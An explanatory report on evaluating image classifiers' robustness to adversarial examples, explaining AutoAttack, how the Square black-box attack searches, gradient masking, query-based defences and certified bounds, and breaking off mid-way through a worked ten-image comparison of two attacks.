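# Does robustness to AutoAttack's Square attack imply robustness to other black-box attacks?

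## What are black-box attacks, and what does AutoAttack run?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a machine-learning model misclassify it. The best-known cases involve image classifiers, programs that score a picture against each class on a fixed list and answer with the highest-scoring one. To test how well a classifier withstands such alterations, researchers attack it and count the pictures on which they succeed. Since 2020, many of them have used AutoAttack, a bundle of four attacks with fixed settings. Three of the four need access to the model's inner workings. The fourth, Square, is a black-box attack, which uses only the scores that the model returns. The question in this report is whether a model that withstands Square, or the whole bundle, will also withstand other black-box attacks.

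An image in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour pictures in ten classes, has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers between 0 and 255. If an attacker changes each number by at most 8, so that a value of 120 may end up anywhere from 112 to 128, a photograph of a frog still plainly looks like a frog to a person, though perhaps a little grainy. An ordinary classifier will usually misclassify it, provided the attacker chooses the changes well. Random noise of the same size rarely causes a misclassification, and attacks differ mainly in how they search for changes that do.

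### Threat models and robust accuracy

The threat model is the set of altered images that an attacker may use. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020), which introduced AutoAttack, defines this set as all valid images at a distance of at most ε from the original. An image in that set is adversarial if its highest-scoring class is not the correct one.

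A robustness result under one measure of distance is no substitute for a result under another, because each measure allows different changes. The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single number, so the frog example has an l-infinity threat model with ε = 8/255 (by convention, pixel values run from 0 to 1). The l2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The usual l2 limit for CIFAR-10 is 0.5. This allows a change of about 2.3 steps out of 255 to each of the 3,072 numbers, or a change of half the range to a single number. A change of 8 steps to every number has an l2 norm of about 1.74, well over that limit.

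*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues), the paper behind a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, defines robust accuracy as the share of images that a model classifies correctly under every perturbation in the threat model. Computing it exactly is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, and exact methods do not scale to models of useful size. In practice, researchers run an attack and report the share of images that the model still classifies correctly. This figure is an upper bound, because a better attack might cause the model to misclassify more of the images. Proofs of robustness, known as certificates, give a lower bound, but it is often very far below the true value, especially for models that were not trained with certification in mind.

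The attack success rate gives much the same information from the attacker's side, but papers divide by different totals. A well-known CIFAR-10 classifier by Madry and colleagues correctly classifies 87.14% of unaltered test images, and 44.04% after AutoAttack. The attacks therefore changed the result from right to wrong for 43.10% of all test images, or 49.5% of those the model originally classified correctly. Including the images that the model got wrong without an attack gives 55.96%. All three rates are defensible, but papers that calculate the rate differently can't be compared directly.

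### What the attacker can see

A threat model in this sense doesn't specify what the attacker knows about the classifier. An attacker who has the classifier's weights can compute gradients, which measure how fast the classifier's error grows as each pixel value rises. Attacks that use gradients are called white-box attacks. The standard one is PGD (projected gradient descent), which repeatedly moves the picture a small step in the direction that increases the error, then brings it back within the threat model if it has left.

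*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes three settings in which the attacker doesn't have the model's weights. In the setting that gives the attacker the most information, the attacker sends images to the model and gets back the score or probability of every class. Attacks for this setting are called score-based, and Square is one of them. It recolours randomly placed square patches and keeps a change if it lowers the correct class's score relative to the highest score among the other classes. Most older score-based attacks instead estimate the gradient by querying the model with slightly different images and comparing the scores, which takes many queries when an image has thousands of pixel values. The query budget is the number of queries the attacker may make for one image.

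A decision-based attacker sees only the predicted label. RayS, an attack by Chen and Gu, searches for the direction in which a straight line from the original image reaches a different label in the shortest distance. Each query shows only whether the label at one point differs from the original.

The remaining attacker doesn't need to query the target. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes an adversarial image on another model, the surrogate, and then tries it on the target. This works to the extent that the two models make the same mistakes. The same algorithm can be used for both white-box and transfer attacks. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2020) uses BIM, a simple iterated gradient attack, with 20 steps as a white-box attack and with 10 as a transfer attack.

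An attacker who has the model's weights can also run any black-box attack, and one who has its scores can also run attacks that use only the predicted label. More access therefore makes an attacker at least as capable, but a particular white-box attack can still be far less effective than a particular black-box attack on the same model, which is why AutoAttack includes a black-box attack alongside its white-box ones.

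### Gradient masking

Gradient masking occurs when a model's gradients are useless to an attacker even though adversarial examples, altered images that fool the model, exist. It can arise by design or by accident, and merely rescaling a model's scores can cause it. Suppose a classifier gives an image scores of 10, 8, 4 and 2 for four classes, and the first class is correct. Softmax converts these scores into a probability of about 0.88 for the correct class. PGD typically uses the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of that probability, and here the gradient is usable. Multiplying all the scores by 100 preserves their order on every image, so the classifier makes the same decisions and has the same adversarial examples. But the probability of the correct class is now so close to 1 that single-precision arithmetic can't register the difference. The computed gradient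 is therefore zero, which gives PGD no direction in which to change the image.

Croce and Hein found that almost every entry of the gradient was zero in a published defence by Atzmon and colleagues. Simply dividing the model's scores by a constant before running PGD gave them a much more accurate estimate of its robustness. Other cases are harder to undo. A defence by Xiao and colleagues makes the classifier a discontinuous function of the image. Its scores jump as the image changes, so the slope at one point is a poor guide to the scores a short step away.

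Square never uses gradients, so gradient masking should not affect it. This argument does not cover all black-box attacks. Andriushchenko and colleagues point out that attacks which estimate the gradient from score differences also suffer from masking, because they estimate the same useless gradient. Even Square may overcome masking only partly, as *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) reports for one family of masking models.

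White-box attackers know more about a model than black-box attackers do, so if a black-box attack does better, the model's gradients are probably misleading. Croce and colleagues added a flag to AutoAttack for evaluations that may be unreliable. Their example is the model of Xiao and colleagues. Square lowered that model's robust accuracy by more than ten percentage points after the white-box attacks had finished.

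### The four attacks

By 2020, many defences that looked strong in their own papers had been broken soon afterwards. Croce and Hein attributed much of this to how the defences were tested. Many papers relied on PGD or a weaker attack with a step size chosen by hand, and a poor choice can make a model look robust when it isn't. Even papers that tried to follow the guidelines for careful evaluation could get it wrong. Croce and Hein therefore fixed every setting of their test in advance, for all models and datasets, so that the result would not depend on the skill or patience of the person running it.

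The first attack in the suite uses APGD, a version of PGD introduced with AutoAttack, to maximize the cross-entropy loss. APGD starts with a large step size of 2ε. At preset checkpoints, it halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss or if the best loss so far has stopped improving. After each halving, it resumes from the best image found. It runs for 100 iterations from a single starting point. This schedule deals with the choice of step size, but the rescaling problem still affects the cross-entropy loss.

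The second attack is APGD again, with a different loss and a target. The attacker picks a wrong class and pushes the image towards it, and does so for each of the nine wrong classes with the highest scores, 100 iterations apiece. The loss is the targeted difference of logits ratio, or DLR ("logits" being the raw scores). Write z(y) for the score of the correct class, z(t) for that of the target, and s₁, s₃ and s₄ for the highest, third-highest and fourth-highest scores. The loss is then

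−(z(y) − z(t)) / (s₁ − (s₃ + s₄)/2).

Multiplying every score by 100 or adding a constant to every score leaves the loss unchanged, because the factor or constant cancels. In the four-class example above, with the second class as target, the loss is −2/7 before and after the rescaling. The targeted version, which goes through targets one by one, gave a lower robust accuracy than the untargeted one in 35 of 36 comparisons on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. On one model, the figure dropped from 49.40% to 37.54%.

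FAB, the Fast Adaptive Boundary attack, runs third, again with nine targets and 100 iterations for each. While APGD searches for any misclassified image within distance ε, FAB searches for the nearest one. It does this by repeatedly treating the boundary between the correct class and the target as flat, and it succeeds if the image it finds is within ε. FAB uses gradients of the raw scores, so it still works when the slope of the cross-entropy loss vanishes. Croce and Hein chose the targeted version partly because the untargeted one requires too much computation on datasets with many classes.

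Square is last, with a single run of 5,000 queries. That is half the 10,000 for which its original schedule of patch sizes was made; the suite keeps the schedule and simply stops early. (For models that answer at random, AutoAttack has a separate procedure.)

An image counts as broken if at least one of the four attacks finds an adversarial example for it. Croce and Hein want the attacks to differ for two reasons. First, an attack may fail almost completely on some classifiers, but in their tests at least one of the four always worked. Second, two attacks that break nearly the same number of images may break different ones, so together they break more than either does alone. Croce and Hein also ran each attack separately, and five of the models they tested show how much the results can differ. These are the defences of Atzmon and Xiao, Madry's classifiers for CIFAR-10 and MNIST (a collection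 of handwritten digits), and a model by Pang and colleagues that combines several networks. Madry's two models come from adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the model during training and teaches it the right answers for the attacked images. All figures are percentages of test images classified correctly, under l-infinity threat models.

| Model | No attack | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | FAB, targeted | Square | All four |
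|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madry, CIFAR-10 (ε = 8/255) | 87.14 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 |
| Madry, MNIST (ε = 0.3) | 98.53 | 90.57 | 90.57 | 93.69 | 88.56 | 88.50 |
| Atzmon, CIFAR-10 (ε = 0.031) | 81.30 | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.73 | 47.99 | 40.22 |
| Xiao, CIFAR-10 (ε = 0.031) | 79.28 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 |
| Pang, CIFAR-10 (ε = 0.02) | 93.44 | 0.18 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 88.55 | 0.00 |

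On the Atzmon model, the cross-entropy attack barely lowers accuracy, while the other three cut it roughly in half. On the Xiao model, FAB breaks no images, and Square is by far the strongest attack. Square is also the strongest single attack on eight of the nine MNIST models, and on the ninth it ties with targeted APGD at zero robust accuracy. On the Pang model, however, Square alone gives a robust accuracy of 88.55%, even though gradient attacks break the classifier on practically every image.

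### What the combined figure leaves out

Croce and colleagues state that in a standard evaluation, each of the four attacks after the first runs only on the images that the earlier ones failed to break. The released code does this by keeping a flag for each image, clearing it when an attack succeeds, and passing on only the images whose flag is still set. Square runs fourth, so it is tested only on images that survived three gradient attacks.

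This saves computing time and, apart from some randomness in the attacks, doesn't change the overall result. But it means you can't tell from a leaderboard figure how well Square did. On the Madry CIFAR-10 model, Square alone broke 34.04% of the test images. In the combined result, the targeted DLR attack had already reduced accuracy to 44.28%, and the final accuracy was 44.04%, so Square, which ran last, could have lowered it by at most 0.24 points.

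In *Less is More?*, Melis, Scionis and colleagues measured the contribution of each stage on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and four models from RobustBench. They define attack success rate as a share of all test samples. On the first model, which was adversarially trained, the success rate under the l-infinity norm was 28.6% after the first attack and 32.2% after the second. The remaining attacks did not raise it further, though adding Square nearly doubled the running time, from about 1,258 to 2,449 seconds. Results were similar for the other two adversarially trained models. On the fourth model, whose defence relies on masked gradients, Square raised the success rate from 75.6% to 86.5%.

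The zero for the first model means that Square broke no images that the gradient attacks had missed. Square may still be able to break hundreds of the images that those attacks broke. Any image that survived the suite also survived Square, so robust accuracy under Square alone, at the same settings, can't be lower than under the suite. It can be much higher, by 9 points on the Madry model and by 88 on the Pang model. Measuring it requires running Square alone on the whole test set. Some papers do publish separate results. For example, *Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy* (Torp, Smith and Breuer, 2026) gives the worst case over the standard four attacks in its main text and the accuracy under each attack in an appendix.

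Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as "the minimal test for any new defense", not as the ultimate attack. On 48 of 49 deterministic models, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported, by more than 10 points in 13 cases and more than 30 in 8. But its fixed settings can miss adversarial examples that a longer search finds. When Croce and Hein gave Square 10,000 queries and ten restarts against the Xiao model, robust accuracy on 500 images was 8.0%, compared with 20.44% in the standard run. Stronger attacks have appeared since. *Efficient Robustness Evaluation via Constraint Relaxation* describes one that lets the image temporarily exceed the permitted distance during the search. In tests on 105 robust models, it had a higher success rate than AutoAttack and needed a small fraction of the computation.

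## How does the Square attack search, and what does it need from the model?

Square is a form of random search, an optimization method that Rastrigin introduced in 1963. It makes a random change to the current candidate, measures the result, and keeps the change only if the result improves. Square differs from earlier attacks of this kind mainly in which random changes it tries. Andriushchenko and colleagues designed these changes around the way image classifiers process pictures, which makes the search fast but also dependent on certain features of the model. A defence that removes one of those features can stop Square and still leave the model open to other attacks.

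### The l-infinity search, step by step

The search tries to lower the margin loss, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. The loss is positive while the model classifies the image correctly. When it turns negative, the model has misclassified the image and the attack stops.

The attack begins by covering the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. For each stripe, and separately for red, green and blue, it chooses at random whether to add ε or subtract it. The first candidate therefore already uses the full permitted change almost everywhere. (Pixel values close to black or white can't always move that far, so the attack clips them to the valid range.)

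At each later step, the attack picks a random position for a square and a random sign for each colour channel. Inside the square, it adds 2ε or −2ε to each channel's values, depending on the sign, then clips the result to within ε of the original image. Since the values were already at +ε or −ε from the original, all of a channel's values inside the square end up at the same extreme. The attack then queries the model once. It keeps the new image if the margin loss is lower than the best so far, and otherwise discards it. Andriushchenko and colleagues restrict the search to these extremes because successful l-infinity perturbations usually lie there.

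The squares get smaller as the search goes on, so early changes are coarse and later ones refine them. The attack sets each square's area as a fraction p of the image and rounds the side to the nearest whole pixel. With a budget of 10,000 queries, it halves p after 10, 50, 200, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 steps, and for other budgets it scales these points proportionally. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the recommended starting value is p = 0.05. On a 224 by 224 pixel image, the side then shrinks from 50 pixels to 3.

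For example, suppose the Square attack starts from a grey image of 4 by 4 pixels with ε = 8, and a made-up classifier has a margin loss of 0.6 on that image. Brightening a pixel in the top half by 8 raises the loss by 0.1, and darkening it by 8 lowers the loss by 0.1. In the bottom half, the effects are reversed. The random stripes change the four columns by +8, −8, −8 and +8, and the attack then proposes three squares of 2 by 2 pixels.

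| Query | Proposed change | Margin loss | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stripes over the whole image | 0.6 | Starting point |
| 2 | Top-left square to −8 | 0.2 | Kept |
| 3 | Bottom-right square to −8 | 0.6 | Discarded |
| 4 | Bottom-left square to +8 | −0.2 | Kept; the model errs |

The stripes achieve nothing here because their effects on the top and bottom halves cancel. The top-left square takes two pixels that the stripes had brightened and darkens each by 16 steps, so the loss falls by 0.4. The bottom-right square would undo that drop. The last square takes the loss below zero, and the attack ends after four queries.

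The l2 version needs a different kind of change because the l2 norm limits the total size of the perturbation, so a larger change in one place leaves less room for change elsewhere. The attack starts from a 5-by-5 grid of tiles instead of stripes. At each step it picks two windows at random, erases the perturbation in one, and uses the norm this frees to add a new pattern in the other. The pattern has two peaks of opposite sign that fade towards the edges, since l2 perturbations tend to concentrate on a few pixels. The total norm stays at ε, except when clipping to valid pixel values reduces it.

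### Why masked gradients matter less

NES (natural evolution strategies) is an attack that estimates the gradient. It queries the model at random points around the current image and averages their offsets from the image, with weights that depend on the loss at each point. Roith, Bungert and Wacker (2025) use a Taylor expansion to explain that this average approximates a multiple of the gradient when the offsets are small (*Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies*). This is why masking hampers NES too.

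Square takes larger steps than these. When a proposal changes a pixel value, it normally moves that value by 2ε, the full width of the permitted range. The attack then only compares two losses, so it doesn't matter if the loss is flat or jagged close to an image, provided that images further apart still have different losses.

In *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026), classifiers trained by reinforcement learning resisted PGD substantially better than classifiers trained in the usual way, but scored almost the same under Square (11.96% against 11.6%). The training had mostly made gradients harder to use. When both methods were combined with adversarial training, the reinforcement-learning model had a clear lead under Square, with 32.41% against 19.55%.

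### What the convergence result proves

Andriushchenko and colleagues also prove a convergence result for random search. It concerns a loss g that is smooth, meaning that its gradient can't change faster than some constant L allows. The random update δ must average out to zero, and it must satisfy two further conditions at each step, where γₜ is the step size and C and D are positive constants:

E‖δ‖² ≤ C γₜ²

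E|⟨δ, v⟩| ≥ D γₜ ‖v‖ for every direction v.

The first condition limits the typical size of an update. The second requires updates to have some component, on average, along every possible direction. Whichever way the loss slopes, a random update then has some chance of going downhill, and the search throws away the updates that go uphill. On average, each step lowers the loss by at least Dγₜ/2 times the length of the gradient, less a penalty of LCγₜ²/2 for curvature. Adding this up over T steps, with step size γ/√T, gives

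min E‖∇g‖ ≤ 2/(γD√T) · (g(start) − E g(end) + γ²CL/2),

where the minimum is over the steps of the search. The bound on the gradient shrinks as T grows, though slowly: halving it takes four times as many steps.

The second condition fails for the squares that the l-infinity attack uses. In a checkerboard direction, neighbouring pixels have opposite signs. A 2-by-2 square of uniform colour covers two plus signs and two minus signs, so its component along the checkerboard is zero wherever the square lands. (The checkerboard gives pixel (k, l) the sign (−1)^(k+l). The paper's supplement prints (−1)^(kl), which doesn't cancel over such a square.) If only a fine checkerboard could lower the loss, uniform squares with even sides would give the search no first-order guidance towards it.

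The proof does cover a variant that chooses the sign of each pixel in the square independently. This variant succeeded on every image in a test on an ImageNet classifier, but it needed 153 queries on average, compared with 73 for Square. Even for this variant, the theorem holds only under idealized conditions. It ignores the limit ε and the valid range of pixel values, and it assumes smaller steps for longer planned searches, while Square always makes full-size changes. It also requires a smooth loss, but many networks have kinks, and the margin loss has them at points where the highest-scoring wrong class changes.

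Even a theorem that covered the real attack would guarantee only that Square reaches a point where the gradient is small. The model may still classify the image at that point correctly, even if an adversarial example exists elsewhere. On a model with masked gradients, the gradient may already be small at the starting image. A failed Square run therefore proves nothing about the images it didn't try, and the evidence for Square's effectiveness comes from experiments.

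### What the attack needs from the model

In the 4-by-4 example, the model gives the right label after each of the first three queries. Only the drop in margin loss from 0.6 to 0.2 shows that the second image is worth keeping. Square therefore needs scores that show small progress. It loses this information completely if the model returns only labels, and loses much of it if the model rounds its scores coarsely.

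Square's success also depends on the form of the scores it receives. Multiplying all the raw scores by 100, which defeats PGD, doesn't affect Square if it receives those scores, because the order of any two margin losses stays the same. If it receives only probabilities, and the correct class's probability always rounds to 1, a good square and a bad one may give the same loss. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) proposes a defence that deliberately distorts the scores without changing the predicted label.

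Square also needs the model to return the same scores each time it receives the same image. If the scores in the example varied randomly by 0.5 between queries, Square might discard the top-left square and keep the bottom-right one. A single loss measurement that was too low would keep misleading the attack, because it compares every later proposal with the lowest loss it has recorded and never measures that candidate again. Adding noise to the image or the scores therefore interferes with the search, as does randomly rescaling the raw scores, the method in *Random Logit Scaling* (2026). If the model multiplied its scores by 4 on the second query, the true improvement to 0.2 would appear as 0.8, worse than the starting value, although the label would still be right.

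Square also needs enough queries, and the number depends heavily on the size of the permitted change. On ResNet-50, a standard ImageNet classifier, Andriushchenko and colleagues needed 73 queries on average at ε = 0.05 (12.75/255) and 652 at ε = 4/255. A service that allows each user 100 queries would block many of these attacks. Another option is to detect the long series of nearly identical images that the attack sends. *Meta-Learning the Search Distribution of Black-Box Random Search Based Adversarial Attacks* (Yatsura, Metzen and Hein, 2021), which is mainly about a stronger version of Square, suggests rejecting sequences of inputs that differ from one another by no more than some ε. Neither measure removes adversarial examples from the model, so an attacker who computes one on a surrogate model can still submit it in one query.

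Finally, Square needs a model that is sensitive to square-shaped changes. Andriushchenko and colleagues designed the attack for convolutional networks, which begin by sliding small filters over the image. A change can affect a filter most when it covers the filter's whole window. A 6-by-6 square fully covers 16 positions of a 3-by-3 filter. A 4-by-9 rectangle has the same area but covers 14, and a 2-by-18 strip covers none. Andriushchenko and colleagues prove that, for a given area, a square or the shape closest to one covers the most positions. They offer this as intuition because the argument applies only to the first layer.

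Uniform colour helps for a similar reason. If the loss slopes the same way across a neighbourhood, the effects of the 100 pixels in a uniform 10-by-10 square add up. If each pixel's sign is chosen independently, most of the effects cancel, and the total is typically closer to that of 10 pixels.

Tests on ResNet-50 support both ideas. With scattered pixels and independent signs, the attack needed 401 queries on average. Squares with independent signs reduced the average to 153, and uniform squares reduced it to 73. Uniform rectangles needed 93. With uniform squares, replacing the initial stripes with random noise raised the average from 73 to 91 and the median from 11 to 26.

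More than one type of network meets the requirement. Andriushchenko and colleagues tried Square on networks with dilated convolutions, whose filters skip pixels, and it fooled them on every image in 48 to 86 queries on average. Transformers process an image as a sequence of patches instead of sliding filters across it. In *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision*, Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach (2026) ran Square on the transformer ViT-B/16 and succeeded on 99.9% of 1,000 correctly classified images. The median was 102 queries, compared with 31 on Inception-v3, a convolutional network. They attribute the difference to the stripes, which suit convolutional networks better.

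A developer could weaken this sensitivity by training a model on images with flat-coloured patches until it largely ignored them. The model might still fail to resist a finer pattern from a gradient attack or a surrogate. The ensemble by Pang and colleagues shows how large the gap between robustness to Square and to gradient attacks can be, since it withstood Square on most images but did not withstand gradient attacks. However, its accuracy figures don't show which of Square's requirements it fails to meet.

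### How strong is it when the conditions hold?

Andriushchenko and colleagues compared Square with five other score-based attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images, with ε = 0.05 and at most 10,000 queries per image. The three target networks were trained normally and had no defence. The table gives the results for Square and for two of the other attacks that they ran on all three networks. Failure rates are shares of the images that the model originally classified correctly, and the query averages cover only successful attacks.

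| Attack | Inception-v3: failures, average queries | ResNet-50: failures, average queries | VGG-16: failures, average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandits | 3.4%, 957 | 1.4%, 727 | 2.0%, 394 |
| SignHunter | 1.0%, 471 | 0.1%, 129 | 0.3%, 95 |
| Square | 0.3%, 197 | 0.0%, 73 | 0.0%, 31 |

SignHunter, which came closest to Square in average queries, needed 1.8 to 3 times as many. On VGG-16, Square's median was a single query, so the stripes alone fooled the model on at least half the images Square broke. Using fewer queries matters to an attacker who pays for each one, but it matters less for judging robustness, because all the attacks in the table eventually broke nearly every image.

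The l2 version did less well. On Inception-v3 with ε = 5, it failed on 7.1% of the images, which was still better than Bandits at 9.8%. But in targeted attacks, where the attacker chooses the wrong class in advance, Square did worse than Bandits, failing on 33.5% compared with 24.5%.

Post-averaging, a defence by Lin and colleagues, averages the network's output over random points on several spheres around the image. The defended models seemed highly robust to PGD with ε = 8/255, with an accuracy of 88.4% on CIFAR-10 and 76.1% on ImageNet, but Square reduced these figures to 15.8% and 0.4%. Although the defence is random, averaging over many points probably kept the outputs consistent enough for Square's search to work.

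### How much do the settings matter?

On undefended models, Square is not very sensitive to its settings. Andriushchenko and colleagues varied the initial area from 1.25% to 40% of the image on ResNet-50. At every setting, the attack succeeded on every image and needed fewer than 140 queries on average. Across ten random seeds, the average was 72 queries, with a standard deviation of 2. *Evaluation of Four Black-box Adversarial Attacks and Some Query-efficient Improvement Analysis* (Wang, 2022) tested two other schedules for shrinking the squares. One was worse on all three ImageNet networks, and the other was slightly better on two and worse on the third. Painting 16 squares per step instead of one raised the average on ResNet-50 from 78 queries to 194.

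The choice of loss can matter more. *Opportunistic Target Selection* (Tariolle and Yger, 2026) compared two losses on ResNet-50 at ε = 8/255, with up to 15,000 queries. Square succeeded on 98.7% of images with its usual margin loss but on only 85.0% with cross-entropy. Cross-entropy rewards any drop in the correct class's probability, so the search may push the image towards one wrong class and then another. The margin loss always measures how far the correct class is ahead of the closest wrong class. When Tariolle and Yger made the cross-entropy version pick the leading wrong class early and keep targeting it, its success rate rose to 98.0%. The samples were small, around 100 images, but the gap between the two losses is wide.

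On adversarially trained models, the query budget and the schedule visibly affect the robustness estimate. Yatsura and colleagues tested different versions of Square on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images at ε = 8/255. One target was a model by Wong and colleagues, which has an accuracy of 83.34% on unaltered test images and 43.21% under AutoAttack. The figures below are its robust accuracy in per cent, averaged over five runs.

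| Version of Square | 500 queries | 1,000 queries | 2,500 queries | 5,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original schedule | 69.7 | 63.5 | 55.1 | 50.8 |
| AutoAttack's schedule | 69.5 | 63.9 | 57.4 | 53.6 |
| Learned controller | 63.9 | 59.1 | 53.0 | 49.8 |

An evaluator who stopped at 500 queries would overestimate this model's robustness by more than 25 points. Even at 5,000 queries, the schedule for shrinking the squares affects the result. AutoAttack's shortened schedule starts with squares that cover 80% of the image, and on a CIFAR-10 image their side shrinks from 29 pixels to 4 by the end of the run. The original schedule, rescaled to 5,000 queries, starts at 30% and shrinks the side from 18 pixels to 1. The original schedule was stronger by 2.8 points on this model, but AutoAttack's was stronger by 1.3 and 0.5 points on two robust ImageNet models.

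The learned controller in the last row replaces the fixed schedule with two small neural networks. One sets the size of the next square from the number of queries already used and the share of recent proposals that lowered the loss. The other raises the probability of colours that have worked well on the image so far. Yatsura and colleagues trained both networks on a single adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model, using its gradients and runs of 1,000 queries. After training, the controller needs only a model's scores, so the resulting attack, called Meta Square Attack, can be run on other models as black boxes. The controller keeps the squares large for longer when proposals often succeed, and on one model it chose black and white more often than other colours.

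Yatsura and colleagues report improvements of up to 20%, but robust accuracy falls by that much only in targeted attacks on undefended ImageNet models. On ResNet-50 with 5,000 queries, the share of images that withstood the targeted attack fell from 34.4% to 12.1%. Their test on 16 robust CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench is more relevant to robustness evaluation. Compared with the better of the two fixed schedules, the controller lowered robust accuracy there by an average of 4.29 points at 500 queries, 3.87 at 1,000, 1.63 at 2,500 and 0.38 at 5,000. At 5,000 queries, the change ranged from a 1.0-point drop to a 0.1-point rise. Better proposals therefore help most when queries are scarce. In the l2 setting, the controller still lowered robust accuracy by nearly 2 points on each of two models at 5,000 queries, but the resulting estimates were more than 9 points above AutoAttack's.

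Extra queries help more against some models than others. Tariolle and Yger ran the cross-entropy version on 50 images against an adversarially trained ImageNet network. Most images either fell within 100 steps or survived the full query budget, and 22 survived. A longer search can help against other models, as it did against the model of Xiao and colleagues. It made little difference on Madry's MNIST model, where Andriushchenko and colleagues gave Square 20,000 queries and 50 restarts and reached 88.25% robust accuracy, compared with 88.56% for AutoAttack's single run.

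### Newer score-based attacks

Krone and colleagues developed RIBA, a rival to Square. For each image, it trains a tiny neural network to predict how well a perturbation will work and uses the predictions to choose the next one. On an undefended CIFAR-10 network, both attacks succeeded on all 9,498 correctly classified images, but RIBA needed 107 queries on average and Square needed 147. On ImageNet the results were mixed. With Inception-v3, Square was faster on most images, with a median of 31 queries against RIBA's 66, but on the hardest 5% of images RIBA averaged 2,069 queries and Square 2,779. With ViT-B/16, RIBA had a lower median than Square, 79 against 102, but a higher average, 311 against 204.

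*Superpixel Attack* (2025) replaces the squares with regions that follow the content of the image. *Power Homotopy for Zeroth-Order Non-Convex Optimizations* (2025) tests a general-purpose optimizer that looks for small perturbations. On 100 selected images each from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, Square succeeded every time. The optimizer matched it on the first two datasets with much smaller perturbations, but succeeded less often on ImageNet. Square uses the full ε from the first query instead of looking for the smallest change, so it can show that an adversarial example exists within ε but not how close the nearest one is.

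Most of these comparisons use undefended models, on which Square already succeeds for almost every image, so they mainly measure speed. Robust models are a harder test. *RobustBlack* (2024) also notes that Square's performance can vary significantly between architectures and datasets. Krone and colleagues tested RIBA on one of the strongest adversarially trained models on RobustBench. RIBA fooled the model on 18 of 100 correctly classified images, the same number as PGD with 10,000 steps, but they didn't run Square on that model.

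## What does surviving one attack prove about another?

The claim that robustness to Square implies robustness to another black-box attack can be logical, statistical or about rankings. The logical claim is that the other attack fails on every image where Square fails. Someone choosing a test for a new model may mean only the statistical claim, that models which do well against Square usually do well against the other attack. Someone comparing leaderboard entries may mean that both attacks rank the models in the same order.

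### What evidence would each meaning need?

A single image that survives Square but not the other attack refutes the logical claim that surviving Square implies surviving the other. To establish the claim, you need either a proof or the results of both attacks on every image. Once you have both results, you don't need to infer one from the other, so only a proof is of much use.

The statistical claim needs results for both attacks on many models, and a few exceptions don't refute it. *RobustBlack* makes a claim of this kind after testing 13 black-box attacks on eight ImageNet defences, concluding that robustness to white-box attacks could serve as a proxy for robustness to black-box ones. Such a pattern holds only for models similar to those in the sample. If those models were all adversarially trained, the pattern is weak evidence about a model that masks its gradients.

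Testing the ranking claim requires pairs of models whose accuracies differ by more than chance. With 1,000 test images and an accuracy near 50%, the standard error of each figure is about 1.6 points, so a one-point lead means little. Rankings can also reverse by a wide margin. In Croce and Hein's tests, a CIFAR-10 model by Zhang and Xu scored just ahead of one by Carmon and colleagues under Square, but 23 points behind it under the full AutoAttack suite.

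Robustness to Square can imply robustness to a second attack in one sense but not in another. Suppose the second attack always leaves accuracy exactly ten points lower than Square does. Accuracy under Square then perfectly predicts both accuracy under the second attack and the ranking of the models. Yet every model classifies at least a tenth of the images correctly under Square but incorrectly under the second attack. Or suppose accuracy under the second attack is always within three points of accuracy under Square. Square is then a good predictor, but if two models are one point apart under Square, you can't tell which will do better under the second attack.

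### Bounds from above and below

For a given model, set of test images and threat model,

certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy after any attack.

Better attacks can lower the upper bound on robust accuracy, and better proofs can raise the lower bound, because an image without a certificate may still have no adversarial example.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, describe interval bound propagation, a simple way to compute a certificate. It starts with the range of values that each pixel may take, then works out the range of every intermediate value in the network, layer by layer. This gives a lower limit on the correct class's lead over each other class. If all these limits are positive, no permitted change can alter the classification.

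The interval method takes little compute, but its bounds can be very loose. Suppose an attacker can shift some quantity t anywhere between −1 and 1, and the network computes a = t + 2 and b = t + 1. The correct class's lead is a − b, which is always 1, so the image is safe. The interval method finds that a lies between 1 and 3 and b between 0 and 2. It then subtracts the highest b from the lowest a, although the two can't occur at the same value of t. This gives a lower limit of −1 on the lead, so the method can't certify the image. Another method, CROWN, avoids this error by tracking how a and b both depend on t.

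The lower bound on robust accuracy depends on the method of proof as well as on the model. Zhang and colleagues took a small MNIST network that had been trained to give good interval bounds at ε = 0.3. The interval method certified 89.32% of the test images. CROWN certified 34.74% and the convex adversarial polytope only 2.23%, although both are typically tighter than intervals. All three figures are valid lower bounds on the network's robust accuracy, which must be at least 89.32%. A low certified accuracy is therefore not evidence that a model is easy to attack, nor does high accuracy after an attack prove that it is robust.

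### Two attacks on ten images

Suppose a model classifies ten images correctly, and two attacks each break four of them.

| Image | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | broken | broken | broken | broken | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Attack B | – | – | broken | broken | broken | broken | – | – | – | – |
| At least one | broken | broken | broken | broken | broken | broken | – | – | – | – |

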